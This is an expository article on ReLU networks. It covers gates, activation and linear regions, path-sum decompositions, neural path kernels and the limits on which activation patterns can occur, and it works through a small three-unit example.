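# Context-dependent subnetworks and activation pathways in ReLU networks

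## ReLU gates, activation patterns and linear regions

A feedforward neural network is a function built from layers of small units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes a result to the next layer, until the last layer gives the output. In a ReLU network, the units between input and output are rectified linear units, which pass on their sum if it is positive and output zero otherwise. For any given input, some units therefore output zero, and the rest form a smaller, linear network. Another input may set different units to zero and so run through a different linear network. Researchers study which of these context-dependent subnetworks a network can have, how training produces them, and whether dividing a network into them is a sensible way to explain its behaviour.

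### The gate

A unit has one weight for every number it receives, and a bias, which is a constant. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds the products and adds the bias. The result is the unit's pre-activation, z, and the ReLU turns z into max(0, z). The same operation can be written as a product:

ReLU(z) = g · z, where g = 1 if z > 0 and g = 0 otherwise.

The number g is the unit's gate. The unit is still nonlinear, because g depends on z, but all of the nonlinearity is now in g. Once g is fixed, the unit is linear, since it outputs either its pre-activation or zero. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) made this observation in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* when arguing for ReLUs in deep networks. They also noted that about half of the hidden units output exact zeros after a uniform random initialisation of the weights.

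A unit with a pre-activation of exactly zero outputs zero whether its gate counts as on or off, and authors differ on which convention to use. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, count the gate as on, while Alexandr and Montúfar (2025), in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, count it as off, which is also the convention in the formula above.

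For a whole layer, collect the weights in a matrix W and the biases in a vector b, and put the gates on the diagonal of a matrix D whose other entries are all zero. Multiplying by D keeps the values of the active units and erases the rest. A network with two hidden layers is then

f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

and multiplying out the brackets gives

f(x) = (W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁)x + (W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃).

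Only x and the two D matrices change from input to input. The list of all the gates for one input is its activation pattern. Inputs that share a pattern have the same D matrices, so for those inputs the network computes one fixed matrix times x plus one fixed vector. This is an affine map, often called "linear" in the literature. Sudjianto and colleagues give the closed form for any number of layers.

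A zero on the diagonal of D has the same effect as deleting the corresponding unit, because it cancels every weight into and out of that unit. The active subnetwork for an input consists of the units whose gates are on and the weights that join them. Glorot and colleagues described a ReLU network as an exponential number of linear models that share parameters. The network has far too few weights to set all those models independently, and changing one weight alters every model whose active subnetwork contains it.

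### A network with three units

Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, use an example small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, a first hidden layer of two units with pre-activations h₁ and h₂, and a second hidden layer with a single top unit:

h₁ = −x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 4

top = ReLU(h₁) − ReLU(h₂) + 2

output = ReLU(top) − 1

At the input (1, 4), h₁ is 3 and h₂ is 1, so top is 3 − 1 + 2 = 4 and the output is 3. All three gates are on, so each ReLU returns its input unchanged, and the output is (−x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 4) + 2 − 1, which simplifies to −2x₁ + 5.

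At (1, 2) the second unit's pre-activation is −1 and its gate is off. Its term disappears, the map is −x₁ + x₂ + 1, and the output is 2. The table adds two inputs at which the top unit is off. (Three gates have eight conceivable settings, not all of which occur in this network.)

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | top | Gates of h₁, h₂, top | Affine map | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1, 1, 1 | −2x₁ + 5 | 3 |
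| (1, 2) | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1, 0, 1 | −x₁ + x₂ + 1 | 2 |
| (4, 5) | 1 | 5 | −2 | 1, 1, 0 | −1 | −1 |
| (5, 3) | −2 | 4 | −2 | 0, 1, 0 | −1 | −1 |

The map at (1, 4) does not depend on x₂, although both first-layer units use it. When both units are on, increasing x₂ raises the output through the first unit and lowers it by the same amount through the second. When the second unit is off, only the first unit's effect remains. With x₁ fixed at 1, the output therefore rises with x₂ until x₂ reaches 3, where the second gate opens. Beyond that point, the output stays at 3.

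The linear maps of these two neighbouring regions differ only by the contribution of the unit whose gate differs. The first map minus the second is −x₁ − x₂ + 4, which is −h₂. That contribution is zero on the line where the gate switches, so the output bends there but does not jump. The network can also be divided more finely into the separate chains of units that lead from input to output, but the activation pattern alone determines the linear map.

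### Regions of input space

An activation region is the set of all inputs that share one activation pattern. Three inequalities define the region containing (1, 4). The first gate is on when x₂ > x₁ and the second when x₁ + x₂ > 4. When both are on, the top unit's pre-activation is −2x₁ + 6, so its gate is on when x₁ < 3. The region is a wedge of the plane that is open upwards, and the output is −2x₁ + 5 throughout it.

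The same procedure works for any ReLU network, and it explains why activation regions are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it. First-layer pre-activations are affine functions of the input, so each first-layer gate restricts the input to one side of a flat boundary. With those gates fixed, second-layer pre-activations are also affine in the input, so their gates add more flat boundaries, and the same is true of each later layer. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) gives this argument. Finitely many flat boundaries define each region, so it is a convex polytope, if the term includes unbounded shapes.

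Across the whole input space, a deeper unit's boundary usually bends. The top unit switches along the line x₁ = 3 where both first-layer units are on, but along x₁ + x₂ = 6 where only the second is on. The two pieces meet at (3, 3), on the line where the first unit switches. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows that, apart from exceptional choices of weights, such a boundary can bend only where it meets the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer.

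A linear region is a largest connected set of inputs on which the network's output follows a single affine formula, regardless of which gates are open. Hanin and Rolnick note that authors often conflate linear regions with activation regions. The inputs (4, 5) and (5, 3) have different activation patterns, so they lie in different activation regions. But the output is −1 throughout both regions, and the regions touch, so together they form one linear region. The two kinds of region differ mainly when a whole layer outputs zeros (here a layer of one unit), because the gates below it then have no effect on the output. Two neighbouring activation regions can also have the same affine map by coincidence. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, for typical weights, most activation regions have different maps, and the numbers of activation regions and linear regions are close.

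Linear regions need not be convex. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give a six-unit network that computes max(−v, min(0, −u)) from inputs u and v. The points (−4, −1) and (4, 3) lie in the same linear region, where the output equals −v, but at their midpoint (0, 1) the output is 0, not −1. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature, which give counts of 7, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 3 for this network. The count of 7 is the number of activation patterns and includes two regions with no area.

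The first two of those definitions depend on the network's units, while the other four depend only on the function the network computes. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have the same linear regions but different activation regions. Activation regions are the relevant ones for studying what happens inside a network, although crossing from one to the next may change nothing in the output.

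In *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) use activation regions to explain control policies, which are networks that choose actions for an autonomous system. They write out the inequalities for the input's activation pattern, add the condition that the chosen action beats the alternatives, and delete every inequality that the others already imply. Suppose we want to explain why the three-unit network gives a positive output at (1, 4). The added condition is x₁ < 2.5, which makes x₁ < 3 redundant, so the explanation is x₂ > x₁, x₁ + x₂ > 4 and x₁ < 2.5. Any input that meets these conditions gives a positive output, but so does (1, 2), which fails the second condition. An explanation taken from one region is exact for that region, but it can make a condition seem necessary for the decision when the condition only marks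 where a gate switches.

### Three meanings of "subnetwork"

The word "subnetwork" has at least three uses in this literature, and results about one do not carry over to the others without argument.

Each input determines its own active subnetwork. Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, record it as a string of zeros and ones called a submask, and propose that training leads similar inputs to activate similar subnetworks. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, call the same string a spline code. The active subnetwork reproduces the network's output for its input exactly, but a network can have a great many such subnetworks. Sudjianto and colleagues found that heavily parametrised networks had regions containing only one training example, and treated this as a serious fault. A linear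 model that applies to one example is of little use for understanding how the network handles any other. *REALM* (2026), a method for fitting simple models to a network's behaviour, therefore merges the regions into a small number of groups before fitting the models.

A pathway is a group of units that switch on and off together across many inputs. Identifying one depends on the dataset and usually involves some approximation. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between pathways and the gates of individual units. It uses gated deep linear networks, in which externally supplied gates switch linear modules on or off for each input, to imitate ReLU networks. Copying every unit's gate on every input always gives a perfect imitation, but Jarvis and colleagues reject that solution as uninformative. They look for as few distinct gating patterns as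 possible, since a short list would expose the network's functional modules.

Other authors use "subnetwork" to mean a part of the weights. Pruning permanently sets some weights to zero, which leaves the same subnetwork for every input. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) let the relevant part vary with the input. They split the weights into vectors called parameter components, which add up to the original weights, and train the split so that as few components as possible matter on any one input. Weights that the network repeatedly uses together on different inputs may belong to one mechanism.

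A weight may have no effect on the output for a given input even when every ReLU is active. At the input (0, 5), all three units of the example network are on, so the active subnetwork is the whole network. But the two weights on x₁ multiply zero, so deleting them would leave the output at 5. A subnetwork defined by individual weights can exclude these two, but one defined only by which gates are on can't.

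Interpretability research also uses a related term, the circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph. Its nodes may be components, such as whole layers, or features, which are properties that the model represents. A circuit can thus cut across all of these divisions.

### Context, and why one unit is hard to explain alone

Context means a part or property of the input that determines which response is wanted. In the task that Jarvis and colleagues study, the input encodes an object and, in separate positions, one of several contexts. The output should include some of the object's properties in every context and others in only one. A linear network cannot do this, because it can only add a fixed contribution for the context to a fixed contribution for the object. Gates make it possible, because a context cue with a strongly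 negative weight to a unit pushes the unit's pre-activation below zero and removes everything the unit would have contributed about the object.

A unit's effect on the output therefore depends on which other units are on, so interpreting the unit on its own can't account for its effect on every input. In the example network, adding 1 to h₁ at the input (1, 4) raises the output by 1. At (4, 5) the same addition doesn't change the output, because the top unit is at −2 and stays off.

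Black and colleagues based their proposal on this difficulty. Many units in real networks respond to unrelated things; one in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to dog noses and to metal poles. Researchers often study directions, which are weighted combinations of units, in the hope that each direction has one meaning. Yet when Black and colleagues scaled up one layer's activations for a picture of a cougar, leaving their direction unchanged, the network classified it as a cheetah. In a purely linear network without biases, scaling could not have changed the predicted class. Here it pushed later units across their thresholds, which changed the subnetwork. They therefore suggest interpreting directions within a polytope, where the network is linear, and allow that the same direction may mean something different in another polytope. They also expect nearby polytopes to have similar maps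 and meanings; otherwise, every polytope would need its own explanation.

Exact regions of this kind require hard gates. Large language models such as Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 use smooth activation functions, in which the factor that multiplies the pre-activation varies continuously instead of jumping between 0 and 1. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, froze these factors, the attention weights and the normalisation terms at their values for one input text. This gave a linear map that reproduced the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million. But even a slightly different input needs a new map, whereas a ReLU network applies the same map throughout a region.

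## The output as a sum over paths

Within an activation region, a ReLU network applies a fixed matrix and vector, which come from multiplying out its weight and gate matrices. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products, so writing out these sums splits the output into one term for each path through the network.

Take a network with two hidden layers and one output, and leave out the biases for the moment. Let i run over the input coordinates, j over the first hidden layer and k over the second, and write g for a unit's gate. The output is

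f(x) = Σ xᵢ · W₁[j, i] · gⱼ · W₂[k, j] · gₖ · W₃[k],

summed over every combination of i, j and k. Each combination is a path, a chain that starts at an input coordinate, passes through one unit in each hidden layer and ends at the output. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, sort the factors of each term as follows:

- The activity of a path, A(x, p), is the product of its gates. It is 1 if every gate on the path is on and 0 otherwise.
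- The value of a path, v(p), is the product of its weights.
- The neural path feature, φ(x, p), is the input coordinate at the start of the path times the path's activity.

The output is then the sum of φ(x, p) · v(p) over all paths p, which is the inner product of a feature vector and a value vector. This can be proved for any depth by replacing each pre-activation with its own weighted sum, layer by layer, from the output back to the input. In this form the network resembles a linear model whose inputs are the path features, but the features and values are not fully separate because the weights that make up the values also determine the gates.

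A bias enters the network at a unit, so its path starts there. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) defines the value of such a path as the bias times the weights that follow it. The number 1 replaces the input coordinate, and whether the path is active also depends on the gate of the starting unit. The output's own bias is a path with no weights or gates, so it is always active. With bias paths included, the sum is exact, and Gonon and colleagues prove this for networks that may include skip connections and max-pooling.

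### The three-unit network, path by path

The three-unit network of Lim and colleagues computes h₁ = −x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 4, top = ReLU(h₁) − ReLU(h₂) + 2 and output = ReLU(top) − 1. It has four paths from the inputs and three non-zero bias terms. The path from x₂ through h₂, for example, has weights 1, −1 and 1, so its value is their product, −1. The bias of −4 at h₂ is multiplied by the last two of these weights and becomes +4.

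| Path | Value | Term at (1, 4) | Term at (1, 2) | Term at (4, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ → h₁ → top | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| x₂ → h₁ → top | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| x₁ → h₂ → top | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ → h₂ → top | −1 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| bias of h₂ → top | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| bias of top | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| bias of output | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum | | 3 | 2 | −1 |

The sums match the outputs of the network. At (4, 5) the top unit is off, so every path through it is inactive.

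Lim and colleagues use the word "path" for a connected set of hidden units, without a starting coordinate. One of their paths therefore collects all the terms that run through the same hidden units. The first two rows of the table merge into (−x₁ + x₂) and the next three into (−x₁ − x₂ + 4):

f(x) = (−x₁ + x₂) · g₁ · g_top + (−x₁ − x₂ + 4) · g₂ · g_top + 2 · g_top − 1.

At (1, 4) the first path contributes 3, the second −1 and the remaining biases 1, which again gives 3. The two paths' contributions have opposite signs, and their x₂ terms cancel in the combined map, −2x₁ + 5. Lim and colleagues say that an explanation based on the combined map conveys "mixed messages", and they prefer to explain a prediction by selected paths. They add that the second path alone would put this input in the negative class. That slightly overstates the conflict, since the second path and the remaining biases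 sum to 0 at (1, 4), which is on the border between the classes.

An advantage of path values over individual weights is that they don't change when we rescale a unit's weights in a way that preserves the network's function. For example, doubling the weights into h₁ and halving the weight out of it changes every weight attached to the unit, but the function and the path values stay the same. Gonon and colleagues prove that this holds for any such rescaling by a positive factor.

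Reversing the signs of the weights into and out of h₁ also preserves the path values, but it changes the function. The unit now computes x₁ − x₂, so its gate is off at (1, 4), where it used to be on, and the output there falls from 3 to 0. The path values alone therefore do not determine the function, but Gonon and colleagues note that the path values and the signs of the weights together do.

### How many paths there are

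A network with n inputs and L hidden layers of w units has n · wᴸ paths to each output, not counting those that start at biases. Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained a fairly small network, with four hidden layers of 128 units, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. The network has only about 150,000 weights, but each output has 784 · 128⁴ paths, or about 210 billion. If half the units in each hidden layer are on, one path in sixteen is active, or about 13 billion per output.

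A fifth hidden layer would multiply the number of paths by 128 but add only 16,384 weights. *Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks* (Satkiewicz, 2025) concludes that networks usually described as having too many parameters have far too few for their number of paths. Paths share weights, so their values can't vary independently. In the MNIST network, a single weight between two hidden layers lies on 12.8 million paths to each output, and changing it changes the value of all of them.

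Some quantities can be summed over all paths without listing the paths. Gonon and colleagues compute the sum of the absolute path values by replacing every weight and bias with its absolute value and running the network once on an input of all ones. In the three-unit network, this gives 2 and 6 at the first-layer units, 10 at the top unit and 11 at the output. The absolute values in the table also sum to 11.

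This sum gives an upper limit on how fast the output can change. If no input coordinate moves by more than some amount, the output of the three-unit network moves by at most 11 times that amount, though the true limit is 2. Much of the difference comes from adding the sizes of the path values, which leaves out all cancellation between them. Gonon and colleagues used the same kind of sum to bound how much worse ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, does on new images than on its training images. The bound was about 30 orders of magnitude too large. Cancellation may not account for all of that gap, but even a complete list of path values is clearly a poor guide to how the whole network behaves.

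### Why the terms cannot be read one by one

The expansion is an exact identity, but treating a single term as the effect of its path is problematic.

At (1, 4), the path from x₂ through h₁ has a term of 4. No other path uses the weight from x₂ to h₁, so we can remove this path by setting that weight to zero. The output then falls from 3 to 0, rather than to −1, as subtracting the term would give. Without the input from x₂, the pre-activation of h₁ is −1, so its gate closes and the path from x₁ through h₁ loses its term of −1 as well. A term gives a path's contribution with all the gates held fixed, but each gate depends on all the inputs to its unit, including those that arrive along other paths.

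Individual terms can also jump at points where the output is continuous. At (1, 2.9) the second gate is off and the three terms through h₂ are zero. At (1, 3.1) the gate is on and the terms are −1, −3.1 and 4. They add up to only −0.1, and the output moves from 2.9 to 3, but read separately they suggest that a small change in the input had three large effects. This happens because the gate is 1 for any positive pre-activation, however small. Satkiewicz argues that paths through barely active units add noise to the gradients of ReLU networks, and so computes explanations with smooth gates that give those paths less weight.

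*GLAI* (Mestre, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) reports that only a small fraction of paths contributes effectively to the output, so it might be enough to read those few. To decide which paths to drop, it bounds the average error by the sum, over the dropped paths, of the absolute value of the path times the average size of its feature. For the single input (1, 4), the bound for dropping the three terms through h₂ is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, although dropping them changes the output by only 1. Paths that matter little as a group can thus look important when assessed separately. *GLAI* also freezes the gates and retrains the remaining paths with an independent weight for each. This can work well for training a model, but the result no longer describes the original network.

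### The overlap of two active subnetworks

Paths are more informative when we count how many two inputs share. *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (2026) also treats the relationships between paths as central to explaining what training produces.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh define the overlap of the active subnetworks for two inputs, Λ(x, x′), as the number of paths that start at a given input coordinate and are active for both inputs. In a fully connected network without biases, this number is the same for every coordinate, because every coordinate feeds every unit in the first layer. To compute it, one counts the units in each hidden layer that are on for both inputs and multiplies the counts.

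An example from Alexandr and Montúfar has three hidden layers of two units. The first activation pattern is (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 1) and the second is (0, 1), (1, 1), (0, 1). From each input coordinate, the first pattern has 2 · 1 · 2 = 4 active paths to a given output and the second has 1 · 2 · 1 = 2. Only the second unit of each layer is on in both patterns, so the overlap is 1 path.

Removing the shared path from the first pattern leaves three chains of hidden units, all passing through the lower unit of the middle layer. No subnetwork contains exactly these three, because any subnetwork that contains them also contains the removed one. A subnetwork that narrows to a single unit can only produce outputs along one direction, so its linear map has rank 1, but Alexandr and Montúfar show that the map through these three chains has rank 2. The paths that one input does not share with another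 therefore do not, in general, form a smaller network.

The neural path kernel combines the overlap with the inputs themselves. A kernel is a function that assigns a similarity score to two inputs, and this one is the inner product of their path features:

NPK(x, x′) = Σ φ(x, p) · φ(x′, p) = ⟨x, x′⟩ · Λ(x, x′),

where ⟨x, x′⟩ is the ordinary inner product of the inputs. To see why the two expressions are equal, note that a path starting at coordinate i contributes xᵢ · x′ᵢ if it is active for both inputs and zero otherwise. Each coordinate starts Λ(x, x′) paths of the first sort, so the overlap comes out of the sum as a common factor.

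Lakshminarayanan and Singh illustrate the definitions with a network that has two input coordinates and two hidden layers of three units, which makes 2 · 3² = 18 paths. Suppose the inputs (1, 2) and (3, 1) each activate two units per layer and share one active unit in each layer. Each input then has eight active paths. They share two of these, one starting at each coordinate, so the overlap is 1 and the kernel is 1 · 3 + 2 · 1 = 5. If they shared both active units in the first layer, the overlap would be 2 and the kernel 10. If they shared none in the second layer, the kernel would be zero, however similar the inputs were.

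Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021) emphasise in *Disentangling Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units using Duality* that the agreement between two inputs' active units multiplies across layers, so differences compound with depth. Comparing the activation patterns gate by gate would only add up the agreement in each layer. In a network with four hidden layers and equal numbers of active units, two inputs that share 90% of their active units in every layer share about 66% of their active paths. If they share half of their active units in every layer, they share about 6% of their active paths.

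### Training the weights with the gates fixed

The overlap also appears in a theorem about training. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to its effect on the output, so a step that corrects the output for one input also changes the output for others. The neural tangent kernel measures the strength of this effect between two inputs by taking the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to all the weights, one gradient for each input. Earlier work had shown that this kernel hardly changes during training in extremely wide networks with suitable random initial weights, so what such a network learns from its examples depends on similarities between inputs already present at the start.

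To study the role of the gates, Lakshminarayanan and Singh built a deep gated network from two networks of the same shape. The feature network is an ordinary ReLU network that supplies the gates. The value network receives the same input but multiplies its pre-activations by the feature network's gates instead of its own.

For the theorem, the feature network stays fixed and only the value network trains. Both are fully connected and have no biases. The initial weights of the value network must be statistically independent of the feature network's weights. Each is +σ or −σ with equal probability, independently of the others, where σ is a constant divided by √w. Then, as the width w goes to infinity, the tangent kernel of the value network at the start of training approaches

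(L + 1) · σ^(2L) · ⟨x, x′⟩ · Λ(x, x′),

which is a constant times the neural path kernel. The factor σ^(2L) shrinks as the overlap grows, so the expression stays finite. Apart from constants, it is the inner product of the inputs times the fraction of units in each layer that are on for both.

The proof holds the gates fixed, so the derivative of a path's value with respect to one of its weights is the product of its other L weights. The tangent kernel is therefore a sum over pairs of paths that share a weight. Two different paths that share a weight use different weights in at least one other layer, and the random signs of those weights make the product average to zero. A path paired with itself contributes σ^(2L) on average for each of its L + 1 weights. The average tangent kernel is therefore the path kernel multiplied by (L + 1)σ^(2L). In the 18-path example, where the path kernel was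 5, the average is 3 · σ⁴ · 5 = 15σ⁴.

That average is correct at any width. Taking the width to infinity removes the random variation around it, because the variance shrinks at least as fast as 1/w.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that active subnetworks are "fundamental entities" in deep learning. The theorem supports this well for very wide networks with fixed gates, where training on one input carries over to another according to how similar the inputs are and how many active paths they share. But even in these networks, the kernel measures overlap only by the number of shared units, regardless of which units they are or what they respond to, so it can't be used to identify a pathway or determine what it does.

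The analysis is harder to extend to ordinary ReLU networks, where the independence assumption fails because the same weights determine both the gates and the path values. Lakshminarayanan and Singh argue that this seems to matter little in practice, because networks with frozen random gates reached about the same accuracy whether the trained weights started as a copy of the gating weights or were initialized independently. They also note that activations in extremely wide networks change very little during training, so fixed gates are a reasonable assumption in that limit.

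The theorem does not cover networks of ordinary width, where the gates change during training. Lakshminarayanan and Singh divide training into intervals separated by switching moments. Within an interval, every gate stays the same for every training input, and only the path values change. At a switching moment, at least one gate flips for at least one input, and the path features change abruptly. The gradient contains no term for these flips, because the derivative of a 0-or-1 gate is zero everywhere except at the threshold. Each weight update therefore accounts only for changes in the path values, and gates flip as a side effect. The theorem takes the overlaps between inputs as given and does not explain how training produces them. This omission is substantial because Lakshminarayanan and Singh found that frozen gates from a trained network gave clearly better accuracy than frozen random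 ones.

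## Which gates can be on together

The number of paths that two inputs share depends on their activation patterns. N hidden units have 2ᴺ conceivable patterns, but many never occur for any input, because all the gates depend on the same input and later gates also depend on earlier ones.

### Patterns that no input produces

In the three-unit network of Lim and colleagues, h₁ = −x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 4 and top = ReLU(h₁) − ReLU(h₂) + 2. The two first-layer gates can be on or off in any combination, since some input gives any chosen pair of values for h₁ and h₂. Only the term −ReLU(h₂) can lower the top unit's pre-activation below 2, so the top unit can be off only if h₂ is at least 2, and it is always on when the second unit is off.

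That leaves six of the eight patterns. The missing ones, written in the order h₁, h₂, top, are (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Four of the six occur at the inputs worked through earlier. The other two are (0, 1, 1), which occurs for example at (3, 2), and (0, 0, 1), which occurs for example at (1, 0).

Some combinations of gates within a single layer can also be impossible. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) describes a network for the XOR problem, in which the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs, x and y, is 1. The network's two ReLU units switch along parallel lines, which divide the plane into three regions, each with a different combination of gates. The fourth combination would require x + y to be at least 0 and at most −1, so no input produces it.

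This gap depends on an exact coincidence in the weights. If one line tilts slightly, the two lines cross somewhere, perhaps far from any data, and the fourth pattern appears beyond the crossing. In the three-unit network, small weight changes never produce the two missing patterns. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* proves that in networks without biases, at any depth and for almost every choice of weights, a sufficiently small change in the weights leaves the set of patterns that occur unchanged. A small training step can therefore move an input from one pattern to another without changing which patterns occur.

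For a single layer there is an exact count. Suppose that the boundaries of m units are in general position, which means roughly that no two are parallel and no more of them meet at a point than have to. With n input coordinates, the number of patterns is then

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of m. Hanin and Rolnick quote this as a classical result about how flat boundaries divide a space. If there are at least as many inputs as units, the sum is 2ᵐ and every pattern occurs. With 16 units and 4 inputs, it is 1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820 = 2,517, or about 4% of the 65,536 conceivable patterns. Black and colleagues trace the geometric view of ReLU networks to Nair and Hinton, who noted in 2010 that N units can create 2ᴺ regions. In a single layer, that is possible only with at least N inputs.

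### Why later boundaries bend

A later unit's boundary bends because the formula for its pre-activation changes when an earlier gate switches. In the three-unit network, the top unit's boundary bends at (3, 3), where the first unit switches on and adds h₁ to the top unit's pre-activation. Because h₁ is zero at the switch, the two pieces of the boundary meet there, but h₁ grows beyond the switch, so they run in different directions. The boundary never reaches the second unit's line, so it doesn't bend there.

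Each piece of a new boundary cuts one existing region in two, so a unit in the last hidden layer adds as many regions as its boundary has pieces. Here the first layer makes four regions and the top unit's boundary has two pieces, for a total of six regions.

*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) illustrates the same rule with a network that has two inputs, three first-layer units and one second-layer unit. The three first-layer lines make seven regions, one of them a triangle in the middle. The fourth unit's boundary has six pieces that form a ring around the triangle, so the network has 13 regions out of 16 conceivable on/off patterns. The boundary cannot enter the triangle because all three first-layer units are off there, so the fourth unit's pre-activation equals its bias and never changes sign.

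Because of such bends, a gate can switch more than once along a straight line. On the line from (2, 6) to (6, −1) in the three-unit network, the top unit is on at both ends but off at the midpoint, (4, 2.5). The patterns at the two ends differ only in the first unit's gate, so their Hamming distance (the number of positions in which they differ) is 1, but the line crosses boundaries three times. Gaines and Bi warn that even the shortest route between two regions may have to cross one boundary several times, and the Hamming distance does not count these repeated crossings.

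They also measure how much the gates constrain each other. Two regions are neighbours if they share a face, and their patterns then differ in one gate. Some gates cannot flip alone. At (1, 2), for example, the pattern is (1, 0, 1), and flipping only the top gate would give (1, 0, 0), which no input produces. Gaines and Bi prove that, except for unusual choices of weights, a region has on average at most 2n neighbours, where n is the number of inputs, however wide or deep the network is. Their trained networks with 64 units and 4 inputs had an average of 7.85, so from an average region fewer than eight of the 64 gates can switch alone. The gates were less constrained near real data, since in networks trained on three standard datasets, regions that contained training examples tended to have more than 2n neighbours.

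### What a single layer can gate

The constraints are stricter if only certain inputs matter. In the contextual task of Jarvis and colleagues, each input consists of a one-hot code for the object, here called the item, and another for the context. Each code has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. They state in Lemma 4.1 that every gate a network with one hidden layer can implement on these inputs either depends only on the context or is on for a single input.

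The proof uses two items and two contexts, which give four input vectors:

- item 1 in context 1: (1, 0, 1, 0)
- item 2 in context 2: (0, 1, 0, 1)
- item 1 in context 2: (1, 0, 0, 1)
- item 2 in context 1: (0, 1, 1, 0)

The first two vectors add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do the last two. A first-layer unit's pre-activation is a weighted sum of the coordinates, plus any bias, so its pre-activations for the first two inputs have the same total as those for the last two. If the unit were on for exactly the first two inputs, the first total would be positive and the second would be zero or negative, which is impossible because they are equal. The same argument excludes a unit that is on for exactly the last two. Jarvis and colleagues derive this contradiction from four inequalities between the weights.

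The lemma claims more than this. A unit's gating vector records its gate for every input in a dataset, and with four inputs there are 16 conceivable gating vectors:

| The gate is on for | Gating vectors | Can one unit do it? | In the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| no input, all inputs, or everything in one context | 4 | yes | allowed |
| a single input | 4 | yes | allowed as a special case |
| one item in both contexts | 2 | yes | dismissed as unable to solve the task |
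| item 1 in one context and item 2 in the other | 2 | no | excluded by contradiction |
| three of the four inputs | 4 | yes | not considered |

The last row is a counterexample to the lemma as stated. A unit with weights 2 and −1 for the two items and 2 and −1 for the two contexts has a pre-activation of 4 for item 1 in context 1, 1 for each of the two mixed inputs, and −2 for item 2 in context 2. The unit is therefore on for three inputs, and its gate depends on both the item and the context. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that any gate combining item and context is on for exactly two inputs, which differ in both item and context.

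The argument for ruling out gates that depend only on the item is also too weak for the lemma. It proves that such gates alone cannot solve the task, but the lemma needs a network that solves the task to contain none of them.

A unit's pre-activation is an item weight plus a context weight, so in each context the unit is on for all items whose weight exceeds a threshold set by that context. The sets of items for any two contexts are therefore nested, however many items and contexts there are. A unit can be on for items 1 to 5 in one context and for items 1 and 2 in another, but it cannot be on for item 1 alone in one context and item 2 alone in another.

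Jarvis and colleagues use the lemma to narrow the candidates in a further proof that only one set of gates reproduces the ReLU network's loss during training. Their search did not cover the gates in the last row of the table, so the uniqueness claim is less secure than it appears. The close match they observed between their chosen gates and the ReLU network does not depend on the lemma.

A second hidden layer removes the limit. For example, one first-layer unit can have the weights (1, −1, 1, −1) and another (−1, 1, −1, 1). After the ReLU, the first outputs 2 for item 1 in context 1 and zero for the other three inputs, while the second outputs 2 for item 2 in context 2 and zero otherwise. A second-layer unit that adds the two outputs and subtracts 1 has a pre-activation of 1 for those two inputs and −1 for the mixed ones, so it is on for exactly the pair that no first-layer unit can pick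 out. This works because the ReLU breaks the equality between the two totals, which weighted sums alone would preserve.

A trained network may not use this freedom. When Jarvis and colleagues added a second hidden layer, the first-layer units were on for every input. This made the first layer linear, so the second layer's pre-activations were still weighted sums of the input coordinates, and the single-layer limit applied to its gates.

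### How many patterns occur

Depth can in principle multiply the number of patterns. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) gives a construction with a single input between 0 and 1 in which L layers of n units produce nᴸ linear regions. In *Expressivity Saturation* (2026), Qi, Wei and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of affine pieces along any straight line segment in input space. Within one piece, every pre-activation in the next layer is affine, so each of that layer's n units can switch at most once and the layer can split the piece into at most n + 1 parts. The limit for the whole network is the product of these factors, which for three layers of 32 units is 33³, or 35,937.

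Typical networks come nowhere near it. In 2019 Hanin and Rolnick bounded the average number of activation regions over random weights and biases. For a network with N units and n inputs, where N is at least n, the average number per unit of volume in a large enough cube is at most

(T · N)ⁿ / n!,

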